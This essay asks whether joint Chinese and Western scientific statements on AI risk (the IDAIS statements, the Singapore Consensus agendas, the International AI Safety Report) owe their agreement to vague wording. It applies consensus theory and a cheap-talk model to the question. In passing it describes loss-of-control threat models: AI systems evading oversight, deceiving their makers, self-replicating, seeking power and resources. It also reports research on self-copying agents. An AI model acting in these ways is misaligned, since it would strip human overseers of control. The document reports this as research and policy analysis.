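# Are joint Chinese and Western scientific statements on AI risk agreed only because they are vague?

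## The joint documents and the objection that they are vague

Since October 2023, AI scientists from China and Western countries have signed or co-written a series of texts on the risks of advanced AI. Some are short statements that two or three dozen people signed after a few days of talks. Others are research agendas and surveys of the evidence, each with more than a hundred contributors. A cross-bloc document here means any text on AI risk that scientists working in China and scientists working in Western countries signed or wrote together. The organisers offer these documents as evidence that experts in the two leading AI powers see the same dangers and want the same work done about them. Sceptics answer that people who disagree about everything important can still sign a text if its wording is vague enough.

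Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic build in the United States and Alibaba builds in China. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. An evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. An evaluation is binding if its result decides, by law or by contract, whether developers may train, release or use the system. A red line is a capability or behaviour that developers should never allow in a system. A pause halts or deliberately slows work on frontier AI for a set time or until a condition is met.

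Many of the documents grew out of Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from different countries who have no government authority to commit anyone. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) also mentions track 1.5 dialogues, unofficial talks that some government officials join. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel cites a count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West.

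### The documents

The longest series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the fifth statement in Chinese and English.

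Singapore's government runs the second series. It brought scientists, company staff and officials together in April 2025 to agree on a research agenda, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), and again in May 2026 to update it as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Because so many officials attend, these meetings are closer to track 1.5.

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research chaired by Bengio. The second edition involved over 100 experts, according to its press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026). AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policy recommendations are outside the survey's scope.

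| Date | Kind of text | Participants | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | IDAIS Oxford, statement | About 20 signatories, mostly academics | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Mar 2024 | IDAIS Beijing, statement | 24, including the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI | A ban on developing systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or enable mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks |
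| Sept 2024 | IDAIS Venice, statement | 31, including a former president of Ireland | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai, statement | 32, including an Anthropic researcher and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun | Mandatory safety evaluations, verifiable global red lines, systems that are safe by design |
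| Apr 2026 | IDAIS London, statement | AI scientists and governance specialists, all four founders among them | Testing and delayed release above set cyberattack capabilities, access controls, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus, research agenda | More than 100 participants from 11 countries | Research on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release |
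| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, second edition | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | The same, with research on society's resilience to misuse and failures moved up from a subsection to a main section |
| Jan 2025, Feb 2026 | International AI Safety Report, survey of evidence | Over 100 experts for the 2026 edition, with an advisory panel that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated | No policy; it supplies evidence for policymakers |

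The 2026 Singapore list includes staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is unusual in US-Chinese technology relations. But they all contributed as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their companies to anything.

### Who has called them vague

Governments also issue declarations on AI, and most of the quotable complaints about empty wording are about those. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) dismissed the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 as "a vague agreement" that does almost nothing to make the technology safer. Davies, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety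 despite Paris Summit backlash*, reports that AI experts found the same text "devoid of any meaning".

Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the New Delhi summit of February 2026 also produced no concrete commitments to regulate AI, though 86 countries signed its statement, including the United States and China. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises". She also took the broad endorsement, especially the US signature, as a sign that the industry could accept the statement. Russell, who has signed all five IDAIS statements, was less critical and found the commitments "not completely inconsequential".

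Karman Lucero, in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, asked why the US and Chinese governments' statements were "so lukewarm". Kimmel warns that an agreement on terms the two countries define differently "carries little weight". Both were writing about official talks between the two governments, not about the scientists. Lucero expects most of the useful work to happen in unofficial talks, so it would be wrong to cite him against them.

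Named criticism of the scientists' own texts is much harder to find. Futurism, a technology news site, called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about, but this was a passing remark in a friendly article. The same sentence credits the signatories with plenty of detail on what needs doing, so the criticism is close to the reverse of the usual one. People near the drafting have asked a softer version of the question. In *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited people to a workshop on what was working in the 2025 agenda and what was missing.

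### The objection at full strength

The strongest version of the objection therefore has to come from the texts themselves. It is roughly that the documents are thin agreements, meaning that they settle general aims or research topics but leave probabilities, thresholds, duties and deadlines open. On this view, they had to be thin because a more specific text would have lost signatures.

The Oxford, Venice and London statements are vague about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The Oxford signatories wrote of "a serious risk" that future systems may escape human control (IDAIS, 2023), and the Venice signatories wrote that loss of control "could" lead to catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sign both sentences, and so can someone who puts it at one in two, though the second person ought to want far more drastic measures. The scientists were more definite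 in London when they forecast that groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, but they gave no date or odds for loss of control, which they mentioned in the final paragraph. A sceptic will say that this vagueness reflects disagreement, since the scientists are precise where they agree.

The joint documents contain even less about a pause. The Oxford signatories wanted the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, and the London signatories wanted developers to hold back models above certain thresholds. Both demands concern individual systems. Neither text addresses whether the leading companies and countries should all slow down together. Chinese and American scientists might understandably prefer to avoid that question. Kimmel discusses a proposal for a US-Chinese deal that would include a training pause by 2029, and thinks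 that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise.

The charge of vagueness is weakest on binding evaluations, which the Oxford and London signatories both demanded in effect, though not by name. In Oxford they asked that developers satisfy regulators, before release and during training, that their systems would not cross red lines. In London they asked for testing thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Critics can still object that nobody has filled in the numbers. The London signatories leave governments and developers to set the thresholds. The 2026 Singapore contributors list defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" among the research priorities, and so admit that the lines do not exist yet.

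Disagreement is only one possible reason for general wording. Guest and Williams point out that experts in US-Chinese talks have to avoid spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and revealing how far their own country has got. These limits could keep a text general even when all the participants agree. But Guest and Williams also list red lines, governance frameworks for evaluations and possible routes to catastrophe among the topics that people can discuss at low risk. Secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for leaving out a pause, though it is a reasonable one for leaving out test protocols.

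### What the organisers claim

When the agenda from the first Singapore conference came out in May 2025, Max Tegmark, the MIT researcher who helped organise the conference, said, "The Americans and the Chinese agree." He was talking about work that, in his view, everybody thinks someone should do. In the same AFP report, published by The Star as *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, Bengio spoke of "global convergence around the technical challenges in AI safety". Officials of the Singapore agency behind the conference write in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the Consensus is "not merely a list of ideas" but a practical, shared research agenda.

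The 2025 contributors also gave a reason to expect real agreement. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because a crash hurts both of them. Some AI safety research is similar, since it gives a rival little advantage and an accident anywhere would damage everyone. Tegmark told AFP that the easiest way to get political will is to do the research first. His example was nuclear winter, which Reagan and Gorbachev took seriously although it had never happened. If he is right, an agreement on research topics could matter a good deal later, even if it commits no one to much now.

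None of this contradicts the objection. Tegmark's claim is about work, and Bengio's is about technical challenges. Two people can agree that someone should measure a risk and still differ fiftyfold in their estimates of its size. But these qualifiers are lost when others report the claims. Davies's article on the Singapore agenda had "a global consensus for AI safety" in its headline, which is a much bigger claim than either man made in those remarks.

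### Vagueness, ambiguity and omission

In this argument, the word "vague" covers three separate faults. Strictly, vague wording has no clear boundary, so people with different views can all accept it. For example, the Oxford statement says that "Sufficient human control needs to be ensured for these systems", which people can accept even if they disagree about how much control is sufficient.

Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct meanings, so each side can read it its own way. An example is "AI should be secure and controllable", adapted from a phrase that Kimmel quotes from a speech by Xi Jinping. One reader takes it to mean that AI should not harm its users, and another that a country should protect its own technology from foreign threats.

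Omission means leaving a disputed question out of the text, which can happen even when every sentence is precise. The 2026 Singapore contributors wrote, "AI policy research is out of scope for this report." That sentence is precise, and it leaves out the pause and most of the question of binding evaluations. Omission is arguably the most honest of the three, because signatories who notice a gap know that they have not agreed on what belongs in it, whereas signatories of a vague or ambiguous sentence may each believe that the others share their view.

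Each fault takes different evidence to detect. A close reading of the documents will find vague words and missing questions, but it can't show whether the drafters left a question out because they disagreed about it or because they thought it was someone else's job. The signatories' individual statements can help settle that. If they give widely different odds of losing control, the omission is probably due to a dispute. The International AI Safety Report offers a comparison, because it can describe disagreements that the drafters of a joint statement would tend to cut. Detecting ambiguity requires comparing how Chinese and Western writers use the same terms.

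Theories of agreement help explain how much a signature proves and whether people can have good reasons to agree in general terms. The later actions of companies and governments show whether the texts contained anything to act on, although it is hard to attribute a particular policy to a particular statement. Older cases, such as nuclear arms and climate, have run long enough to show whether loose agreements become binding, and whether they build trust even when they don't. The people who run these talks are realistic about trust. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of Brookings' own long-running dialogue with Tsinghua to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

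## What an agreement in general terms can and cannot show

People who cooperate out of mutual interest, without much trust, can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed that people in a legal dispute try to agree on the result and a narrow explanation of it, without settling the deep principles. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges can both rule that a factory must pay for a chemical spill, even though one wants to deter polluters and the other thinks the victims deserve compensation. Sunstein considered this a strength because it promotes stability and lets people who disagree show each other respect.

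Scientists can do the same. One might support a ban on AI systems that copy themselves because she expects such a system to escape human control, and another because he expects criminals to use it for hacking. Both can sign a statement calling for the ban without agreeing on the odds of an AI takeover. On this account, a joint statement can reasonably leave out probabilities.

But this defence covers agreement on particulars, and a critic can fairly reply that many sentences in the cross-bloc documents state an abstraction, such as "sufficient human control", without the particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also allows for agreement on abstractions. People who write a constitution agree on formulas such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, although they disagree about larger questions of what is good and right. People who live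 under the constitution then agree on particular doctrines and practices. So an early agreement in general terms is defensible if it leads to agreement on particulars.

The comparison may be too favorable to the scientists. "Freedom of speech" acquired a definite meaning because courts decide case after case under it and their rulings are binding. No court decides whether a developer has kept "sufficient" control of a model. The constitutional comparison holds if regulators later adopt the scientists' wording and specify what it requires, but otherwise the wording will remain as vague as it was when they signed it.

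The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with incompatible moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Scientists' signatures on a call for a pause in AI development don't show which kind of agreement they have reached. Scientists in the country that is behind might favour a pause because it would stop the leader from pulling away, which would make the agreement a modus vivendi, and their support would vanish if their own country took the lead. Their support would survive that change if they favoured a pause because they think nobody can yet control a much more capable system.

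Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy in 2021. They were writing about the split between AI policy researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more capable future systems, so applying their argument to China and the West stretches it somewhat. They recommend setting theory aside when the disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and some shared practical problem is urgent. The disagreement over loss of control easily meets the first condition. Whether the problem is urgent is disputed, and Stix and Maas admit that they are assuming it is.

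The drawbacks Stix and Maas list are more relevant here than their recommendation. An agreement that leaves out the parties' reasons can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out where their practical interests diverge. It is also a stopgap, and signing it early can cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. Their most serious worry is that a carelessly drafted agreement may settle on a principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, instead of a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They think the principle would hide the disagreement and also give nobody anything definite to do. So Stix and Maas, who favour such agreements, raise the same objection that is made against the joint documents.

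They also assume that researchers influence governments more when they appear united. This is probably true, but it gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious, because scientists who gain by appearing united will sometimes appear united when they aren't.

### When a consensus is evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller asks when an outsider can infer from experts' agreement that they are right. He argues that the inference works if shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Other possible explanations are that the experts were lucky, that they share a bias that keeps them from seeing the truth, or that they agreed for reasons unconnected with the truth, which he calls a non-cognitive consensus.

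His example of a non-cognitive consensus, taken from John Beatty, is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it hid their major disagreements about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. Scientists who want governments to act on AI could have similar motives for hiding disagreement, but that doesn't prove they have done so.

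Following Margaret Gilbert, Miller treats a consensus as joint acceptance, in which the members agree to let a claim stand as the group's position and to defend it when they speak for the group, even if some of them don't believe it. A scientist could therefore sign the Oxford sentence about "a serious risk" while privately thinking the risk is small but worth a statement. This is not dishonest, but it means a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory thinks.

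He then gives three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation. Each is a matter of degree, and a joint Chinese and Western statement could meet some much better than others.

One condition is social calibration, which means that the parties share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so they understand their agreement in the same way. Miller's counterexample is the consensus document of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, whose drafters left terms such as "reproductive rights" and "women's empowerment" open to several interpretations. Saul Halfon, who studied the conference, called the result a functional consensus because it let very different groups act as if they agreed. For Miller, such a consensus can't be evidence of knowledge. It may still be useful. According to Halfon, much of the Cairo agreement rested on standardising population data across many countries,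 and officials can use standard data whatever they think "empowerment" means.

Researchers can be calibrated even if they disagree about how to interpret a theory. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, and Miller thinks that is enough for a consensus on the theory's empirical content. Chinese and Western AI researchers also share their mathematics and many of their benchmarks, and they are probably well calibrated on how to test whether a model deceives its users. But they have no formalism for "sufficient human control". Calibration is therefore plausible for research topics but doubtful for the sentences about danger, which get the news coverage.

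Miller also asks for apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that several kinds of evidence point the same way and the group isn't ignoring or suppressing any that doesn't. He cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's warning that if a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement carries no more weight than the guru's word. Similarly, a hundred signatures add little if all the signatories have read the same dozen experiments. Readers can check the evidence in a survey like the International AI Safety Report, but a short statement has no room to lay out its evidence. Loss of control is hard to assess even in a survey, because it hasn't happened. Researchers have to rely on experiments with present models and on arguments about future ones, and they disagree about how far the experimental results apply to future models.

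The last condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a scientific consensus, backed by several kinds of study, that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer. Then it turns out that tobacco companies supported all the studies. The evidence is still varied, but nobody should trust it. A consensus deserves more trust if it includes people with different funders and backgrounds.

The main strength of the cross-bloc documents is the diversity of their contributors. Chinese and American researchers live under rival governments, and some of the Singapore contributors work for rival companies. A national bias on one side is unlikely to push the other in the same direction.

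But separate influences can also happen to favour the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. In Miller's account, a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took continually than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. AI safety researchers in both China and the West may gain funding and standing if governments take the risks seriously. Signatories from different countries may also hold similar opinions, because people who think loss of control is a fantasy seldom attend meetings about preventing it. If only worried scientists sign, their signatures show that some scientists in both China and the West are worried, but not how common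 the worry is.

A research agenda could therefore meet all three conditions reasonably well, while a short statement about danger could clearly meet only the one about diversity. The statement may still be true, and Miller says explicitly that a consensus can fail his conditions even when its members have good reasons. But outsiders can't then treat the agreement as extra evidence, and have to look at the reasons themselves.

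### How finely people with different interests can inform each other

Economists have an explanation for vague wording. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because sending it doesn't directly affect either party's payoff and nobody can verify it.

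In the standard worked case, the hidden fact is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose it measures how dangerous the next generation of AI systems will be. The receiver chooses a level of caution, a, and wants it to match the danger. The sender wants slightly more caution than that, by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each of them loses the square of the distance from their ideal:

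receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The sender can credibly report a range, but not an exact number. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the danger is 0.40. The sender would like the receiver to choose 0.45, so if the receiver took numbers at face value, the sender would report 0.45. The receiver expects this and so won't take numbers at face value.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, derives how many ranges are possible. A receiver who learns only that the danger lies in a certain range chooses the midpoint, which minimises the average squared error. If the danger lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise a sender just to one side of the border would prefer the message for the other side. The sender's ideal, the border plus b, must therefore be exactly halfway between the two midpoints,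 which implies that each range is longer than the one below it by 4b.

If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges have lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. Together they have to fill the line from 0 to 1:

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L must be positive, so N ranges fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table gives the most informative outcome for several values of the bias. The last column shows how much the message reduces the receiver's average squared error.

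| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Cuts between ranges | Reduction in receiver's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

With a bias of 0.05, the sender can in effect say "low", "medium" or "high". Because the receiver suspects exaggeration, "low" is fairly precise, while "high" covers more than half the scale. With a bias of 0.2, the sender can distinguish only "very low" from everything else. At 0.25 and above, the receiver learns nothing.

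"Serious risk" looks a lot like a message about the top range. It rules out the bottom of the scale but doesn't distinguish 0.5 from 0.9. In this version of the model, both parties prefer the finer set of ranges whenever it is possible, so a coarse message is as much as the receiver can believe, not a trick by either party. The model also always has an outcome in which the sender's message carries no information and the receiver ignores it, so close interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it.

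All this assumes one sender and one receiver, whereas the members of a drafting committee write a text together for governments, companies and the public. Nobody can estimate b for China and the West and use it to calculate how vague a joint statement should be. The most that carries over is that the further apart people's interests are, the coarser the messages they can believe from each other.

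Economists have also studied variants with several senders. If two senders both know the truth, the receiver can compare their reports and, if the reports differ, choose an action that both senders dislike. Both may then tell the truth despite their biases. Wolitzky warns that the simplest version assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that a single action is worst for both senders whatever the truth is. A government that hears the same warning from Chinese and American experts is in a somewhat similar position. But the check depends on separate reports, and the signatories of a joint statement have agreed on their wording beforehand.

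A variant in which the speaker ranks options is more encouraging for research agendas. A seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, but doesn't care which. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better, because the seller has no reason to lie about that. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both parties gain. Similarly, a Chinese scientist might suspect an American of overstating the danger to slow China down, and still believe her when she says that tests for deception should come before watermarking. If so, scientists could learn a good deal from each other's research priorities even when they can't trust each other's claims about the overall danger. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, however. Once the speaker cares even slightly about which option wins, her ranking may reflect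 that preference, and most scientists do care because they have their own field to fund.

Scientists' statements aren't entirely cheap talk either. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, the listener can verify information, so a speaker can withhold it but can't lie. A published test of an existing model is close to the verifiable end, because other researchers can repeat it. An estimate of the odds of losing control is much closer to cheap talk, although a scientist who exaggerates risks their reputation. This could be partly why the London signatories gave a date for cyberattack capabilities but no odds for loss of control. They may also have disagreed about the odds.

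### What a consensus rule does by itself

Even if the participants had no reason to doubt one another, the drafting procedure could remove the contested parts of a statement. Suppose the drafters work by consensus, keeping a passage only if no participant objects strongly enough to have it removed. If each participant, Chinese or Western, independently has a 5% chance of objecting that strongly to a particular passage, it has about a 36% chance of surviving with 20 participants (0.95^20) and about a 0.6% chance with 100.

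In this example the two blocs don't differ at all. A group of 20 would keep three or four out of ten such passages on average, while a group of 100 would drop all ten about 94% of the time. For a passage to have an even chance of being kept by a group of 100, the drafters would have to word it so that only about one person in 145 would object.

Miller does a similar calculation for a different purpose. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing something, they will almost never all believe it, but at least 90 of them will about 99% of the time. So requiring only 90% support for each passage would keep nearly everything that the consensus rule removes, even if the same people held the same opinions.

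So a gap in a text with 100 contributors is very poor evidence of a dispute between China and the West, since the passage would probably be missing whether or not the two sides disagreed. A gap in a text by 20 people is slightly better evidence. Passages that survive are more informative. If a passage gets past 100 people under this rule, the chance that any given contributor would object was probably below 3%. But people don't object to platitudes, so survival alone doesn't show that a passage has content.

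The calculation assumes that people object independently, but colleagues at one company tend to object to the same things, and researchers under the same political pressures might too. At the other extreme, if two blocs of 50 people each acted as one person with a 5% chance of objecting, the passage would survive about 90% of the time. Real groups are somewhere in between.

Drafters sometimes reword a disputed passage instead of deleting it. They might replace a number with "adequate", or "must" with "should", so that the objector can accept the text. A consensus rule can therefore produce vagueness as well as omission. Diplomats sometimes go further and choose ambiguous wording on purpose.

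### Two tests for a sentence

Two tests help to tell whether a particular sentence has content. Both are this reference's own and have no standing in the literature.

A statement passes the opposite test if some informed researcher would sign its opposite. The Oxford sentence about "sufficient human control" fails, because nobody would sign a statement that insufficient control is fine. An informed researcher could well expect cyberattack capabilities to take longer than a year, so the London forecast about them passes. When Max Tegmark praised the first Singapore agenda as work that everybody thinks someone should do, he came close to saying that it fails the test.

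Testing a sentence by asking whether anyone would sign its negation can be unfair to a research agenda, though. Nobody would sign "researchers should not study deception", but many people would put another topic ahead of it, so it is better to compare an agenda with a different order of priorities. A sentence that fails the test may still be worth publishing if it is meant for politicians who have never heard it.

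A demand passes the five-part test if a reader can tell who acts, what they do, at what threshold, by when, and with what consequence. "Developers should act responsibly" gives only the actor. This invented sentence gives all five: "From January 2028, the regulator will test every new frontier model and block its release if it raises novices' success at a set laboratory task by more than a tenth." The Oxford demands about red lines come fairly close, with developers as the actor, a deadline before release, and shutdown as the consequence. Their threshold is weak because the red lines have no measurable definition. A binding evaluation would need a sentence that meets all five parts.

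A sentence can pass one test and fail the other. "AI will probably escape human control by 2040" passes the opposite test, since many researchers would deny it, but it contains no request for action. A promise to publish the minutes by Friday or return the funding is specific but fails the opposite test, because nobody would argue with it. A demand should pass both tests to count as more than thin agreement.

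Neither test catches ambiguity, and neither can catch an omission, since there is no sentence to read.

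## The Singapore Consensus: agreement on research topics

The charge of vagueness fits the two Singapore agendas better than any other joint Chinese and Western document. Each has more than a hundred contributors, so a contested passage is unlikely to stay in, and each is about research, which almost everyone in the field wants more of. Both are also long enough to check in detail.

### How the agendas came about

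The first Singapore conference was a one-day event on 26 April 2025. A planning committee of eight academics, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and two Tsinghua professors, had prepared a draft for the participants to discuss. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the committee compiled it from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, thirteen of which they name. The participants commented in writing and in person, the writers revised the text several times, and the final version came out on 8 May. Twelve days is quick for a document that more than a hundred people from 11 countries discussed, but most of the content already existed.

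Much of that content was Western. The institutions among the thirteen sources are all British or American: the UK's AI safety institute, the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The academic papers are more mixed, and Andrew Yao co-wrote one. Still, the Chinese participants were mostly commenting on a synthesis of other people's agendas, and accepting someone else's list of topics takes less agreement than drawing one up together.

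The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July. Five of the 14 members of the committee in charge came from organisations based in China, up from two of eight in 2025. One of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI in Beijing. The contributors include staff of several Chinese technology companies and of CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, whereas the Chinese contributors in 2025 came from universities and research institutes. Neither year's list includes anyone from a US federal agency.

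People listed in the two editions did not necessarily endorse everything in them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, describes the people it lists as conference participants who contributed to the process. Neither edition states that every contributor endorses every passage or explains how the writers dealt with objections. However, the standard citation for the first edition includes the participants as co-authors, and academics don't usually leave their names on a paper they reject. The safest reading is that listed people had the chance to comment and were content to stay on the list, though a specialist in watermarking, for example, may have read little beyond the pages on that subject.

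The earlier calculation assumed that anyone who objected strongly could get a passage removed. The Singapore writers aimed for "broad consensus", which leaves room to overrule an objector, so a passage's survival is somewhat weaker evidence that any one contributor had no strong objection to it.

In both years the contributors excluded AI policy research from their scope, which helps explain why the agendas impose no duties on anyone. But they made some policy claims in the executive summary of the 2026 edition. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will adopt the best practices. These claims are fairly pointed for a text with so many company employees among its contributors.

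### A few passages under the two tests

The emptiest sentence in the 2025 edition is probably the one that ends a paragraph on cleaning up training data. After listing several difficulties, the contributors wrote, "Frontiers for future work include addressing these challenges." This fails the opposite test because nobody would sign a statement that researchers should not address the challenges. The heading "Developing Trustworthy, Secure and Reliable Systems" fails for the same reason.

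Other passages are much less vague. In 2025 the contributors wrote that the techniques of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model computes internally, "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". A year later they wrote that it was "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" the techniques offer. An informed researcher could sign either sentence, and many have based their careers on the first being right.

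The passages on scalable oversight, which means using weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, changed in a similar way. The 2025 Singapore Consensus described it as promising research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus added a warning about "safetywashing", which means justifying work as safety research when it brings no net benefit to safety. It said scalable oversight could increase the danger if developers use it to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. Many people at frontier companies would dispute that, so the claim passes the opposite test.

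Few passages are even candidates for passing the five-part test. One of the better ones is a 2026 recommendation that evaluation reports should document the system's version, the test environment, the methods for drawing out the system's abilities and the success criteria. The actor and the action are reasonably clear, but the recommendation includes no threshold, deadline or consequence for an evaluator who omits these details. Most of the other recommendations are for researchers to develop, improve or study something.

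### One heading, two very different opinions

Both editions define loss of control the same way and have a section on assessing its risk. People could gradually hand over control, or AI systems could actively undermine it. The contributors list the abilities that would matter, such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, hacking, and doing AI research. They want to know how often systems use these abilities and why. They agree that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control.

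The 2025 Singapore Consensus added that there was "a lack of expert consensus on the likelihood" of such scenarios, and quoted the International AI Safety Report as saying that some experts find them implausible and others likely. The corresponding section of the 2026 edition doesn't mention this disagreement. It describes the science as immature, calling the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Neither edition gives a probability of its own.

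The later section contains more evidence. The contributors cite experiments on whether AI agents can copy themselves, some by Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai and others by the UK's AI Security Institute. They describe the results as early evidence about particular abilities, not as proof that current systems could escape control. Pan also contributed to the agenda. Miller has this kind of shared evidence in mind when he asks whether the parties to a consensus understand it in the same way.

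But people with wildly different opinions could all endorse this section. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of losing control at 0.1% and another at 50%. Suppose also that it would do damage D of one trillion dollars, a low figure for a catastrophe but an easy one to calculate with. A measure that costs C and removes a share r of the risk is worth its cost, to someone who puts the chance at p, if

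p × r × D > C

The table applies this to two invented measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Value at 0.1% | Value at 50% | Worth its cost if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $5 million | 1% | $10 million | $5 billion | 0.05% |
| Pause | $100 billion | 50% | $0.5 billion | $250 billion | 20% |

Both researchers support the research programme, although the second values it 500 times as highly as the first. Only the second supports the pause. If the damage were greater, a lower chance of it would justify either measure, and above $200 trillion the first researcher would want the pause too. But the chance needed to justify the pause would always be 400 times the chance needed to justify the research.

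Endorsing the heading therefore shows, at most, that a contributor thinks the chance of loss of control is above some very low figure. It may not show even that, since someone who thinks loss of control is impossible could support the research expecting it to prove her right.

### Red lines, binding tests and a pause

In both years the contributors treated red lines and thresholds as research topics. The 2025 agenda lists developing "technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" as future work. The 2026 contributors placed agreed risk thresholds among five needs common to every policy area. Their example is a system that could "substantially assist" malicious users with cyberattacks, which "may be considered an unacceptable risk". There is little here for anyone to object to, because "substantially" is imprecise, "may" is noncommittal, and no one is named to judge the risk.

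However, there was a technical reason for caution about setting precise thresholds. The Singapore Consensus says that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and a threshold isn't much use if nobody can tell whether a system has crossed it.

On binding evaluations, the contributors observe that existing regulations and company commitments already require risk assessments, and that release decisions depend on the results, but they don't ask for further legal requirements. Yet when the first edition came out, Tegmark told Davies he hoped governments would soon treat AI like biotech, where a new drug has to pass trials before companies can sell it. All four founders of IDAIS also sat on the 2026 Singapore committee, a month after the London statement called for legal thresholds. So people who openly want binding tests helped to write an agenda that doesn't call for any. They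 may have been respecting its scope or expecting objections, but they clearly hadn't overlooked the issue.

Neither edition's research agenda contains a proposal to pause or slow frontier AI as a whole, or an argument against doing so. The 2025 contributors discussed off-switches for individual systems, and chips that could block or halt computing jobs that fail an authentication check. The 2026 contributors came closer when they warned that developers' use of AI to automate their own research might speed up progress beyond what society can manage. They said it was important to assess how plausible and how imminent such an "intelligence explosion" is. Their other proposals on this topic are about measuring the automation and checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

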